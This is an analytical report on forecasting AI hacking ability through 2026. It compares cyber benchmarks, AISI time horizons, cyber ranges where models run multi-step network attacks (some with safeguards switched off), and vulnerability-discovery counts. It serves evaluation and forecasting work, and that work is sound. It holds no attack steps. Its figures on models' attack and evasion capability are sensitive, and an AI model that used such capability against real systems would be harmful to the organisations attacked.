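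Smooth metrics are still useful to a forecaster if they predict the abrupt one. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that they could, and Tianshi Li, a computer scientist quoted by Quanta Magazine, similarly complained that Schaeffer and colleagues had not explained how to tell in advance which metrics would jump. On "The Last Ones", the average number of steps gives some warning of complete attacks, although the simple formula overestimated their rate for both models. The average is therefore probably better at showing that complete attacks are near than at predicting their rate.

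### Two OpenAI models on five tests

Irregular's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with its successor, GPT-6 Astra, shows how much the choice of metric matters for current models. Irregular compared the two on the same version of FrontierCyber, its set of challenges on real products, as well as on the multi-stage attacks of CyScenarioBench and three groups of short tasks. The three right-hand columns are this report's own calculations.

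| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in percentage points | Multiple of old score | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) | 23 | 2.5 | 27% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 32 | 2.2 | 44% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% | 15 | 1.2 | 100% |
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% | 6 | 1.1 | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% | 1 | 1.0 | 2% |

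Irregular describes the improvement on FrontierCyber as the largest, which is correct when improvement is measured as a multiple of the old score. In percentage points, CyScenarioBench improved more. By the share of failures removed, vulnerability research and network attacks improved most, although scores on both have reached 100% and can no longer show how good the model is. Evasion, the ability to avoid detection, barely improved by any of these measures.

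The size of the jump on FrontierCyber also depends on which difficulty group is reported, ranging from a 4.5-fold increase on Easy challenges to no progress on Elite ones. Astra's success rate went from 14% to 63% on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium and from 17% to 39% on Hard, and neither model solved an Elite challenge. The older model did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty were a poor guide to that model's performance.

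The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten CyScenarioBench scenarios (90%), but its average success rate was 59%. The 90% figure is more relevant when an attacker can retry freely, and the 59% figure is more relevant when a company would notice a failed attempt.

Different attacks need different combinations of the skills that Irregular tests separately. If an attack needed one success in each of the three groups of short tasks, and these were independent, Sol would succeed 41% of the time and Astra 52% (own arithmetic). Evasion would limit both models, so Astra's perfect scores on the other two skills would add only 11 points. An attack on a network that nobody is watching needs no evasion, so the success rate would rise from 80% for Sol to 100% for Astra. Real attacks are less tidy, but a forecaster still has to decide whether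 the attack in question needs stealth before judging how much Astra's improvement matters.

None of these gains is yet a discontinuity, because two models are too few to establish a trend. At most, we can estimate how much ordinary progress a gain represents. Under Ord's constant-failure model, a rise from 27% to 59% means the failure rate fell by a factor of about 2.5. That equals about 6 months of progress at a doubling time of 4.7 months, or 10.5 months at a doubling time of 8 months, before subtracting the time between the two models (own arithmetic). The conversion is rough because it treats ten different scenarios as equally hard.

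Irregular also reports that Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper than Sol's, assuming both models cost the same per token, but it gives no figure. Cost per success reflects what matters to an attacker better than any of the percentages do, so a future comparison would be more useful if it included that figure.

### Fixing the metric in advance

A forecaster who chooses the metric after seeing results like these can truthfully report either a leap or a standstill. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing any claimed leap by changing the metric, the group of tasks and the wording of the prompts, and by looking for signs inside the model that moved earlier. A leap that survives all this is certainly more convincing. As a requirement it would be too strict, because nuclear weapons would fail it on cost. It is better to decide beforehand which metric matters and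 why, and to write down the following before the model is tested:

- The decision that the forecast should inform. Someone who sets deadlines for installing patches needs to know how cheaply a model can produce working exploits, and a company with a capability threshold needs the score that would trigger it.
- The exact test, including the version, the token budget, the tools, the state of the model's safeguards, and whether one success in several attempts is enough.
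- A graded score to report next to any all-or-nothing score.
- The number of attempts. If the true success rate is 30%, the standard error is about 14 percentage points with ten attempts and under 5 with a hundred.
- The earlier models that set the trend, the shape of the curve, and how many months early a result must be to count as a jump.
- The highest score the test allows, and what to conclude if the model reaches it.
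- One main metric, if the forecaster is following several.

For "The Last Ones", the main metric might be the share of 100 attempts that complete all 32 steps, with 100 million tokens per attempt. The graded score might be the average number of steps completed. If the share of complete attacks rose from 5% to 40% while the average stayed on its trend, the forecaster would record a jump in complete attacks and attribute it mainly to the scoring rule. If both measures were far above trend, the model would have improved unusually fast.

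## Whether AI hacking ability jumped in 2025 and 2026

The best-measured jump of the two years was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It was about seven months ahead of trend on an index of roughly fifteen cyber benchmarks. AISI's time horizons also put Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far above the earlier trend, but AISI's tasks were too short to measure the gap. The two most dramatic results of December 2026 were the defeat of a hardened test network and the discovery of weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. No earlier trend exists for either result, so nobody can calculate how early it came.

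The year 2025 has no obvious candidate for a sudden jump. Progress was fast, but Epoch AI's index rose in roughly a straight line from early 2025 until Mythos Preview. No benchmark score from either year could reach AI Impacts' threshold of ten years of progress, so the sizes of the benchmark jumps below are given in months of progress.

### Time horizons that outgrew the tasks

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon of AI models was doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the 80% horizon, counting from the first reasoning models in late 2024. The February estimate is a fair baseline for judging Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because AISI made it before it had results for either model.

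AISI reported that both models then "substantially exceeded" both trends. The Decoder describes the chart of the results as having a logarithmic scale from 6 minutes to 4 days. The upper error bars for the two new models are very long because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even under the cap of 2.5 million tokens, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

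AISI does not say how many months ahead of the trend the models were, but a rough calculation is possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a horizon of 16 minutes, came out at the end of September 2025, about 6.2 months before Mythos Preview. If Sonnet 4.5 was on the trend, the best horizon in April 2026 should have been about 28 minutes at the slower rate or 40 minutes at the faster one.

Suppose that Mythos Preview's true horizon was 8 hours. This is a reasonable guess, since a model with a 60% chance of solving each of the six long tasks would solve all six less than 5% of the time. Eight hours is 30 times 16 minutes, or 4.9 doublings, so the model was

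8 × 4.9 − 6.2 = 33 months early

on the slower trend, and

4.7 × 4.9 − 6.2 = 17 months early

on the faster one. AISI's estimate of the doubling time falls to 4.1 months if it leaves out one particular model, and even then Mythos Preview would be 14 months early.

These figures are probably too high, because other strong models came out between September and April. If one of them had already reached a one-hour horizon in February, Mythos Preview would be 12 months early on the faster trend and 22 months early on the slower one (own arithmetic throughout). The result is a jump on either trend, but its size depends on a horizon that AISI's tasks could not measure and on a guess about the previous record.

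Software engineering ability shows much less of a jump. Including Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time that AISI calculates from METR's results from 4.2 months to 4.0. A single model can't move a fitted trend very far, but one well over a year ahead of the trend would have moved it more than that. Either Mythos Preview improved more at hacking than at programming, or AISI's suite of hacking tasks exaggerated the gain.

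### An index of fifteen benchmarks

Combining many tests makes it less likely that one saturated test will hide a gain. Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI is a hacking version of its general Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses item response theory, as the AI blogger thezvi explains in *Claude Mythos #3*. The theory comes from the design of exams. It gives each AI model one number for ability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, and then finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores. In the usual form, the predicted score is

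score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, provided that other models link the tests. Near 0% and 100% the curve is almost flat, so a saturated benchmark says little about ability.

Epoch AI counted AISI's four levels of capture-the-flag tasks as separate benchmarks. It scored AISI's cyber ranges by the average number of steps completed rather than the share of attacks completed, which avoids all-or-nothing scoring. It also included SCONE-Bench, a set of 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Only one of the included benchmarks, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, is explicitly about defence.

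The benchmarks allow different numbers of attempts, from one to 16. This matters little if every model gets the same number of attempts at a given benchmark, because the estimate of that benchmark's difficulty accounts for them. The index would be misleading if models were tested under different conditions on the same benchmark, which is harder to rule out when some scores come from developers' own documents and others from published charts.

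On this index, the April version of Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-Bench, where it exploited every contract.

Both intervals exclude zero, so measurement error is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The size of the gap is much less certain, since Epoch AI's interval runs from 3 to 13 months. Whether 7 months is unusual also depends on how much a trend like this normally varies. Farmer and Lafond's relationship implies that a fast-moving technology typically deviates from its trend by about three-quarters of a year's progress in a year, or a little under four months' progress in two months. If Mythos Preview's lead built up in the two months before its announcement, it was therefore about 1.9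 standard deviations above the trend. The ends of Epoch AI's interval give 0.8 and 3.5 (own arithmetic). Earlier models followed a straight line, which suggests that this trend varies less and would make the jump more striking, but the line covers little more than a year.

The Cyber-ECI therefore supports a real jump in exploit development. It gives only weak grounds for saying exactly how large.

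### Two versions under one name

Some people who compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 in the spring found hardly any difference and concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI's explanation is that they were often looking at scores from the early checkpoint.

That checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 on the Cyber-ECI, and the April version was much stronger. If the checkpoint was about as far ahead of the trend as GPT-5.5, the two versions of Mythos Preview were about four months of ordinary progress apart (this report's calculation), which is more than half the size of the jump.

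AISI's results fit this account. Epoch AI treats the newer checkpoint that AISI tested as the April version, so AISI's first evaluation presumably used the weaker one. That checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" exactly as often as GPT-5.5 did.

Saturation also made the models look alike. Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on Cybench and CyberGym, so neither benchmark could show how far ahead of other models it was. The gap became visible only after two harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, came out.

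### The case that progress was continuous

People who accept that the April version was stronger still disagree about whether it broke the trend. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom thezvi quotes, argues that hacking ability mostly improved continuously. Scores on Cybench had risen from 17% to 100% over eighteen months, and people had compared the models first to good college students and then to good graduate students. Alexander adds that a bad enough benchmark can make any steady progress look sudden, much as Schaeffer and colleagues had argued about emergent abilities.

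This is a good objection to headlines about the first model to finish an attack. It is weaker against the Cyber-ECI, which puts scores on a scale of underlying ability, because Mythos Preview is still well above the line there. Cybench can't settle the matter either, because Mythos Preview saturated it.

Ramez Naam made a different objection, about general ability rather than hacking. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, Mythos Preview scored clearly above the trend line through earlier Claude models. Naam put these figures on the same scale as other companies' models and found no acceleration. Claude models had consistently scored well below OpenAI's, and Mythos Preview had moved narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether this analysis was meaningful. thezvi thought it was, but preferred to compare Claude models with each other. Earlier Claude models had weaknesses that lowered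 their ECI scores, and Mythos Preview probably shares them, so its catching up with OpenAI's models should itself change expectations.

Anthropic's past models are the right comparison for predicting its next one. Predicting the best model from any company requires the trend in record results across all companies, which is how AI Impacts treats ships and aeroplanes. Against that trend, Naam's objection is sound for general ability. It does not apply to hacking, because Epoch AI measured Anthropic's and OpenAI's models against the same line and Mythos Preview was still 7 months ahead. Together with METR's software results, this suggests that the jump was mostly in hacking.

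Mythos Preview is larger than Anthropic's earlier models, and thezvi argues that it isn't a break in the trend once one allows for its size and the time that had passed. But thezvi regards Anthropic's renewed ability to train larger models usefully as a break in its own right. Explaining the jump afterwards doesn't make it any smaller, and the explanation would have helped forecasters only if they had known in March how large the next model was and how much the added size would improve it.

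### Finding flaws is a separate question

This evidence has little bearing on vulnerability discovery, where raw counts rose steeply. Across 21 organisations that Epoch AI followed, the number of serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said leading models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

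The number of flaws found rose along with the effort spent looking for them. Anthropic's programme for giving organisations access to Mythos Preview included up to $100 million of free use, so some of the increase would probably have happened with an older model and the same budget. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview also found only one low-severity flaw, and raised four false alarms, in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data that other AI tools had already searched.

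In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, tried to separate the model's effect from that of the effort put into the search, using security fixes in the Firefox browser. He estimates that Firefox fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025 and about 65 a month in February and March 2026, when the search used Claude Opus 4.6 and new supporting software. In April, the search used Mythos Preview and led to up to 271 fixes. Wiblin concludes that the model and the supporting software were both large factors. This is better evidence than a total across many companies, but it still doesn't hold spending fixed.

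The most extreme comparison for exploit development also comes from Firefox. Opus 4.6 produced 2 fully working exploits for one version of the browser, and Mythos Preview produced 181. AI Impacts' method cannot convert this ninetyfold increase into months of progress, because two models are too few to establish a trend. The figures also count only complete successes, so Alexander's argument about bad benchmarks applies directly to them.

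Wiblin was evenly split on whether people had overstated the model's abilities, and withdrew his earlier claim that it could break into almost any computer on Earth. When others pointed to straight lines on graphs, he replied, correctly, that a straight line does not rule out a huge jump in practical impact. But impact has to be measured separately, for example by the number of successful attacks or the cost of a working exploit, and nobody in the dispute had a long enough data series for either.

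### Attacks completed and steps completed

AISI's two older ranges offer another way to compare the same models. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

| Model | "The Last Ones": average steps, of 32 | "The Last Ones": complete attacks | "Cooling Tower": complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | none | none |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 | 3 of 10 | none |
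| GPT-5.5 | shown only on a chart | 3 of 10 | none |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | shown only on a chart | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

AI Impacts' formula doesn't work for the complete attacks because every model before Mythos Preview scored zero on them. The past rate of progress was therefore zero, and dividing by it would make any success infinitely early.

The numbers of attempts are small too. If three of the twenty attempts by Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos checkpoint were bound to succeed whichever model made them, all three would be the Mythos checkpoint's by chance about 11% of the time. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally capable, the newer one would still get at least six of their nine combined successes about 18% of the time (own arithmetic). A first completion is fairly weak evidence on its own that one model is much better than another.

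Average steps are more informative, and AISI's chart shows them for eight models from before Mythos Preview, going back to GPT-4o. However, several of those models had fewer attempts at the full budget, and the oldest stopped at 10 million tokens. AISI described the improvement on its ranges as significant, but the improvement on capture-the-flag tasks only as continued. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) ranks the gains by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps AISI has seen on long attacks.

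There was probably a jump here as well, but AISI has not converted it into months. It also does not independently confirm the Cyber-ECI, because Epoch AI used the average steps on "The Last Ones" as one input to that index.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardened network with no planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls this a rapid advance since April, when the best result was three complete attacks in ten attempts on a small, weakly defended network.

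The record is unlikely to be luck, since a model that succeeded only three times in four would manage eleven in a row about 4% of the time (own arithmetic). AISI also saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done before on AISI's ranges.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack, or at least different from one:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
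- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding. The test therefore says nothing about whether the models could avoid detection.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI says they effectively began like an attacker who already has a foothold.
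- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. This left fewer ways in, but also less to search.

The setup error matters most for interpreting the result, because the test mostly measured moving around inside a network, which is a different problem from getting into one. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. But all three models seem to have taken the test under the same conditions, so the error cannot easily explain why the newer two succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol did not. Thesis9 also reports AISI's caution that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

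AI Impacts' rules can't be used to determine whether this is a discontinuity, because they require at least two earlier data points and Zero Energy has a result from only one earlier model, which scored zero. AISI can't use its older ranges to supply the missing point either, because it knows that Zero Energy is significantly harder than "The Last Ones" but not by how much.

Ord's constant-failure model can still be used to estimate the size of the improvement. If the true success rates were one in ten for GPT-5.6 Sol and three in four for GPT-6 Astra, Astra's failure rate would be an eighth of Sol's. Its time horizon would then be eight times as long, which is three doublings, or 14 months of progress at a doubling time of 4.7 months. The models came out about two months apart, so Astra would be roughly a year early (own arithmetic). Irregular's multi-stage attacks suggest a smaller gain,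 because the same two models were only about six months of ordinary progress apart on them.

The constant-failure model may also be wrong for Zero Energy. With no planted route, a model has to discover a way through, and one missing skill could block every attempt. If that skill was the kind of experimental research that AISI observed in the Astra models, a fairly small improvement could have taken the success rate from zero to 100%. The title of NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) describes the scores well, but we cannot tell from the scores alone whether the underlying ability improved as much.

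Success rates on Zero Energy are already useless for comparing the two Astra models, but the time and money spent on successful runs can still be compared. Constantin reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Most headlines quoted GPT-6.2 Astra's single best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost $50. The median cost fell by a factor of about 2.6 in the eleven weeks between the two releases, which would be a halving every 1.8 months if it continued (own arithmetic). Two models are too few to establish a trend, but a third would make it possible to start applying AI Impacts' method.

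### Weaknesses in cryptography

Four days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) does not name the algorithms or describe the methods. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

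Unlike the Cyber-ECI, this finding has no series of earlier scores for forecasters to compare it with, though it may matter far more than a benchmark score. Cryptographers do have a natural metric, the amount of computation that the best known attack on an algorithm needs. For some algorithms, one could plot how that number has fallen over the decades and estimate how far ahead of the trend a new attack is, which might be years or centuries. Nobody outside the companies and the governments they have told can make this calculation until they know which algorithms are affected and how much less computation the new attack needs.

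A discovery like this is also all or nothing, whereas a benchmark can measure partial progress. When a model almost finds a weakness, there is nothing to publish, so the record would show no progress until the day it succeeded. Two companies made the discovery separately, which is some evidence that the ability had become fairly general among the strongest models but doesn't help much in judging how fast it had been growing.

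### One jump or a faster trend

The table collects the verdicts. Its last column applies AI Impacts' test for a robust discontinuity, and the judgements are this report's own.

| Result | Earlier trend | How early | Clear departure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, AISI time horizon | Yes, since late 2024 | Perhaps 12 to 17 months on the faster trend, on assumed values | Yes, but size unknown |
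| Mythos Preview (April), Cyber-ECI | Yes, since early 2025 | 7 months (3 to 13) | Probably |
| GPT-5.5, Cyber-ECI | Yes, since early 2025 | 3 months (1 to 5) | Doubtful |
| Mythos Preview, average steps on "The Last Ones" | Yes, eight earlier models | Not calculated | Probably |
| Mythos Preview, complete attacks on "The Last Ones" | Only zeros | Cannot be calculated | Cannot be judged |
| Astra models, Zero Energy | One earlier model, at zero | Cannot be calculated | Cannot be judged |
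| Weaknesses in cryptography | None public | Cannot be calculated | Cannot be judged |

AISI said in the spring that it was unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. The two models appeared within a month of each other, so they can show that hacking ability has risen but provide very little evidence of how fast it is rising. That makes them a weak basis for adopting a new pace, even though they may seem to satisfy AI Impacts' rule of waiting for two fast data points first.

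Judging by later models, AI hacking ability appears to have jumped in April and then grown at roughly the old rate. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks, Epoch AI lists 29% for Mythos Preview in April and 37% for its successor, Mythos 5, in June. GPT-6 Astra reached 59% in September. Under the constant-failure model, the rise from April to September implies a doubling time of about 4 months (own arithmetic), close to AISI's 4.7. This estimate rests on ten scenarios and models from two companies, so it could easily be off by a month or two.

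Progress in open-weight models suggests a more lasting change. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October, performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new ranges, though neither completed AISI's hardest range. In July AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leaders, and it says the gap has broadly held. If only the leaders had jumped, the gap should have widened for a while. It didn't, so the open-weight models must have gained a similar amount within months. That makes the April jump look less like the *Great Eastern*, whose record nobody approached for decades, though it doesn't show that the leaders are now improving faster.

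Most of the historical trends in AI Impacts' collection that contained a jump also changed pace at the same time, which gives some reason to expect the same of AI hacking ability. According to Thesis9, AISI sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing.

It is too early to tell the two possibilities apart. The best model in December should have a time horizon about 3.3 times as long as Mythos Preview's if the horizon kept doubling every 4.7 months after April, or about 6.3 times as long if it doubled every 3 months (own arithmetic). Distinguishing these requires measuring a horizon to within a factor of two, but AISI's longest task was already too short for Mythos Preview in April.

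## Why cyber benchmark trends are hard to extrapolate

A forecaster could estimate how many more attacks AI will make possible next year by extrapolating test scores and then working out what the predicted score would mean for real organisations. The first step is difficult because many of the tests are now too easy for the strongest models, and the second because the number of attacks has not closely followed the scores.

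### When a model solves every task

AISI defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which its success rate falls to 80%, so estimating it requires some failures. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the results don't set a firm upper limit on its horizon.

Ord's constant-failure model illustrates how little we can learn from a perfect score. Suppose five of the six tasks take 8 hours, the sixth takes 12, and an AI model attempts each once (own arithmetic).

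| True horizon at 80% reliability | Chance of solving all six tasks |
|---|---|
| 4 hours | 5% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 24 hours | 62% |
| 100 hours | 89% |
| 1,000 hours | 99% |

A perfect score makes a horizon below four hours unlikely, but it gives almost no evidence about whether the horizon is 24 hours or 1,000. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, growing from 24 hours to 1,000 takes 25 months. Several perfect attempts at each task would raise the lower limit on the horizon but still wouldn't set an upper limit.

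Error bars don't solve the problem. AISI calculates them by randomly resampling its existing tasks and attempts, re-estimating the horizon, and repeating this 1,000 times. This shows how much an estimate depends on a few lucky results. But the resampled sets never include a task harder than the hardest one in the suite, so for a model that solves everything, the top of the error bar depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

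Entering such a model's horizon as 12 hours would probably make progress look too slow, and so would leaving out the model, since it is the strongest. It is better to record the horizon as "at least" some value, as medical researchers do with patients who are still alive when a study ends. The fitted trend then has a lower limit on its recent growth and a very vague upper one, which accurately reflects the test results.

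Saturation also makes different models look the same, as GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview did until harder tests came out. On the curve behind the Cyber-ECI, with a steepness of 1, a model whose ability is 4 units above a test's difficulty would score 98.2%, and a model 5 units above would score 99.3%. On Cybench, which has 40 tasks, they would differ by less than half a task. On a harder test, with a difficulty halfway between the two abilities, the same models would score 38% and 62% (own arithmetic).

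Near the maximum score, problems with the test can matter more than differences between models. Epoch AI treats 95% as a perfect score on CyberGym but suspects that the highest achievable score is even lower, because the instructions don't make clear that the model must use the particular software flaw described. A model that crashes the program through another flaw gets no credit. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has reported that leading models cause a crash at least 95% of the time if any flaw counts.

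Harder tests take time to build, and models improve in the meantime. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (reported by Constantin). At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the leading models' time horizon slightly more than doubles in five months (own arithmetic). A test that is slightly too hard for models when its designers start work may therefore be solvable by the time they finish.

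Zero Energy also went from too hard to too easy, with no model in between. A test with many tasks of varying difficulty would have given more information about the trend, even if none of the tasks were as realistic.

Changing a test may also make old and new scores impossible to compare. OpenAI reworked its capture-the-flag setup after its o3 model and used the new version for GPT-5 and later models. Epoch AI keeps the results in two separate sets. Anyone who joined them into one line could mistake the change in setup for a change in the models.

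### What the token cap does to a trend

AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, and this limit causes the newest models to fail sometimes. Without it, they would succeed too often for AISI to calculate their time horizons.

AISI caps the number of tokens a model can use, so the score depends partly on how much the model gets done per token. GPT-5.5 solved one of the six longest tasks reliably only when AISI removed the cap. A later model that was no better at hacking, but used fewer tokens on dead ends, might solve the same task under the cap. Its measured horizon would go up, although the two models would do equally well with unlimited tokens. The later model would be more useful to an attacker who pays by the token, but it would not have learned to do anything new.

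The cap of 2.5 million tokens also becomes tighter as tasks get longer. It amounts to about 9.4 million tokens per hour of expert work on a 16-minute task, but only about 208,000 on a 12-hour task, which is 45 times less (own arithmetic). As models move on to longer tasks, they will more often fail by running out of tokens, so the trend could flatten while the underlying ability keeps growing.

AISI has found that recent models gain disproportionately from larger budgets, so a fixed cap holds them back more than it does older models. Suppose an older model has a horizon of 15 minutes with the cap and 20 minutes without it, while a model released nine months later has a horizon of one hour with the cap and four hours without it. The capped horizon doubles every 4.5 months, and the uncapped one every 2.5 months (own arithmetic on invented figures). A forecast of what a well-funded attacker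 could do would greatly underestimate the rate of progress if it used the capped trend.

The token cap seems to matter less for comparing models of similar ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open-weight model with the closed models that perform about as well. The matches were the same on 70 of AISI's tasks with 2.5 million tokens as on all 96 with 50 million. This gives more confidence in the order of the models, but the growth rate remains uncertain.

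The same number of tokens can also cost very different amounts with different models. At the developers' advertised prices, a cyber-range attempt of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 and $1.19 with the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, respectively. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus (own arithmetic). On "The Last Ones", V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is older and weaker than either version of Opus, so all 71 attempts might stall at the same step. But on tasks that V4-Pro can do some of the time, it could easily be the better choice.

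AISI could test how much the token cap affects the trend by publishing horizons for the same models at, say, 1 million, 2.5 million and 10 million tokens. If the doubling time is about the same at all three budgets, the cap probably has little effect on the trend. If the doubling time gets shorter as the budget grows, forecasters should use the budget that attackers are likely to have.

### Expert hours and a handful of models

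Time horizons are only as accurate as the human completion times used to calculate them, and most of those times are estimates. AISI has few actual timings for the six longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models, and it notes that different experts might have been faster or slower.

If AISI's estimates of how long tasks take experts were all wrong by the same factor, the doubling time would not change, because every model's horizon would shift by that factor. Errors that are proportionally larger for longer tasks would distort it. If the best horizon appears to rise from 15 minutes to 8 hours in two years, it has doubled five times, or once every 4.8 months. But if the 15-minute label is correct and the tasks labelled as 8 hours actually take experts 4 hours, it has doubled only four times, or once every 6 months (own arithmetic).

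Better human timings take a lot of expert time. Three experts working on each of six 12-hour tasks would need 216 hours. If the tasks were eight times as long, they would need 1,728 hours, roughly a year of full-time work for one person. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, models get from the shorter tasks to the longer ones in about 14 months (own arithmetic). The expert time needed to keep human timings up to date therefore grows as fast as the models' horizons.

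There are also few models, so one unusual result could in principle change the slope a lot. But when AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That corresponds to growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times over a year (own arithmetic), a fairly narrow range for a technology forecast.

This check is useful, but all the horizons come from the same suite of tasks, so a mistake in the times for the long tasks would affect every version of the calculation. The check also assumes that the trend is exponential, and it can't detect a change of pace that begins after the last model in the data.

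AISI's own revision was much larger than this range. It shortened the estimated doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, which raised the implied annual growth from a factor of 2.8 to 5.9 (own arithmetic). Mythos Preview soon exceeded even the faster trend. To set realistic error bars, forecasters should give more weight to how often AISI has had to change its estimate than to how little the estimate moves when one model is left out.

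### More flaws found, and more money spent looking

Even someone who could forecast benchmark scores perfectly would not know what will happen outside the tests. The most striking real-world figures are for the discovery of vulnerabilities. At the 21 organisations that Epoch AI followed, the number of serious published vulnerabilities reached 2.4 times its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 3.6 times in May.

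The timing fits the release of Mythos Preview to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. But the count also rose by half from April to May (own arithmetic), and members had been given the same version of the model on 7 April, so some of that later rise must have another cause. Flaws take a while to appear in the public record, so some April discoveries probably count towards May. OpenAI's security programme, Daybreak, also added to the effort.

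Spending is the biggest complication, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits. The number of flaws found is the amount spent on searching multiplied by the number found per dollar. If spending had quadrupled and the number found per dollar had fallen by a tenth, the count would have risen to 3.6 times the baseline, as it did in May. Nobody has published what the 21 organisations spent on searching before and after April, so the rise could reflect a better model, a bigger budget or both.

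A government experiment suggests that results depend a good deal on budget and method. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which nine government organisations used leading models to search their published code. They found 407 weaknesses, some already known, for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each (own arithmetic), excluding the cost of the staff who checked them. The teams concluded that how they used a model mattered more than which model they used. Citing AISI's research, they added that many models at or near the frontier are about equally good at scanning code if the system around them is well designed. If that is right, organisations could have found many of the spring's flaws earlier if somebody had paid for the search.

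Mythos Preview found only one low-severity flaw in curl, a data-transfer program. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the new setup was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI was already very good at finding vulnerabilities. Alternatively, curl may have few serious flaws left after years of audits. One program isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right, but under either one, a much stronger model may find little more in code that people have already searched thoroughly.

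Curl's experience matters for the forecast because the rise in April and May may be temporary. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws that a new model can find, and each month of searching uncovers half of those that remain. The number found each month would fall from 500 to 250 to 125, even though the model's ability had not changed. Extrapolating from the first few months would give misleading results in either direction.

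Mythos Preview may still have brought practical gains that the count doesn't capture. It raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and judged the severity of flaws better, which saves human experts' time. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated it as highly as elite security researchers but said it had found no entirely new kinds of flaw. To isolate the model's contribution, testers would have to give an old and a new model the same code and budget, then compare how many confirmed flaws each one found.

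### Real attacks up to December 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyberattack and cyberdefence within months. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details, so these incidents provide little evidence about the difficult skills the benchmarks measure.

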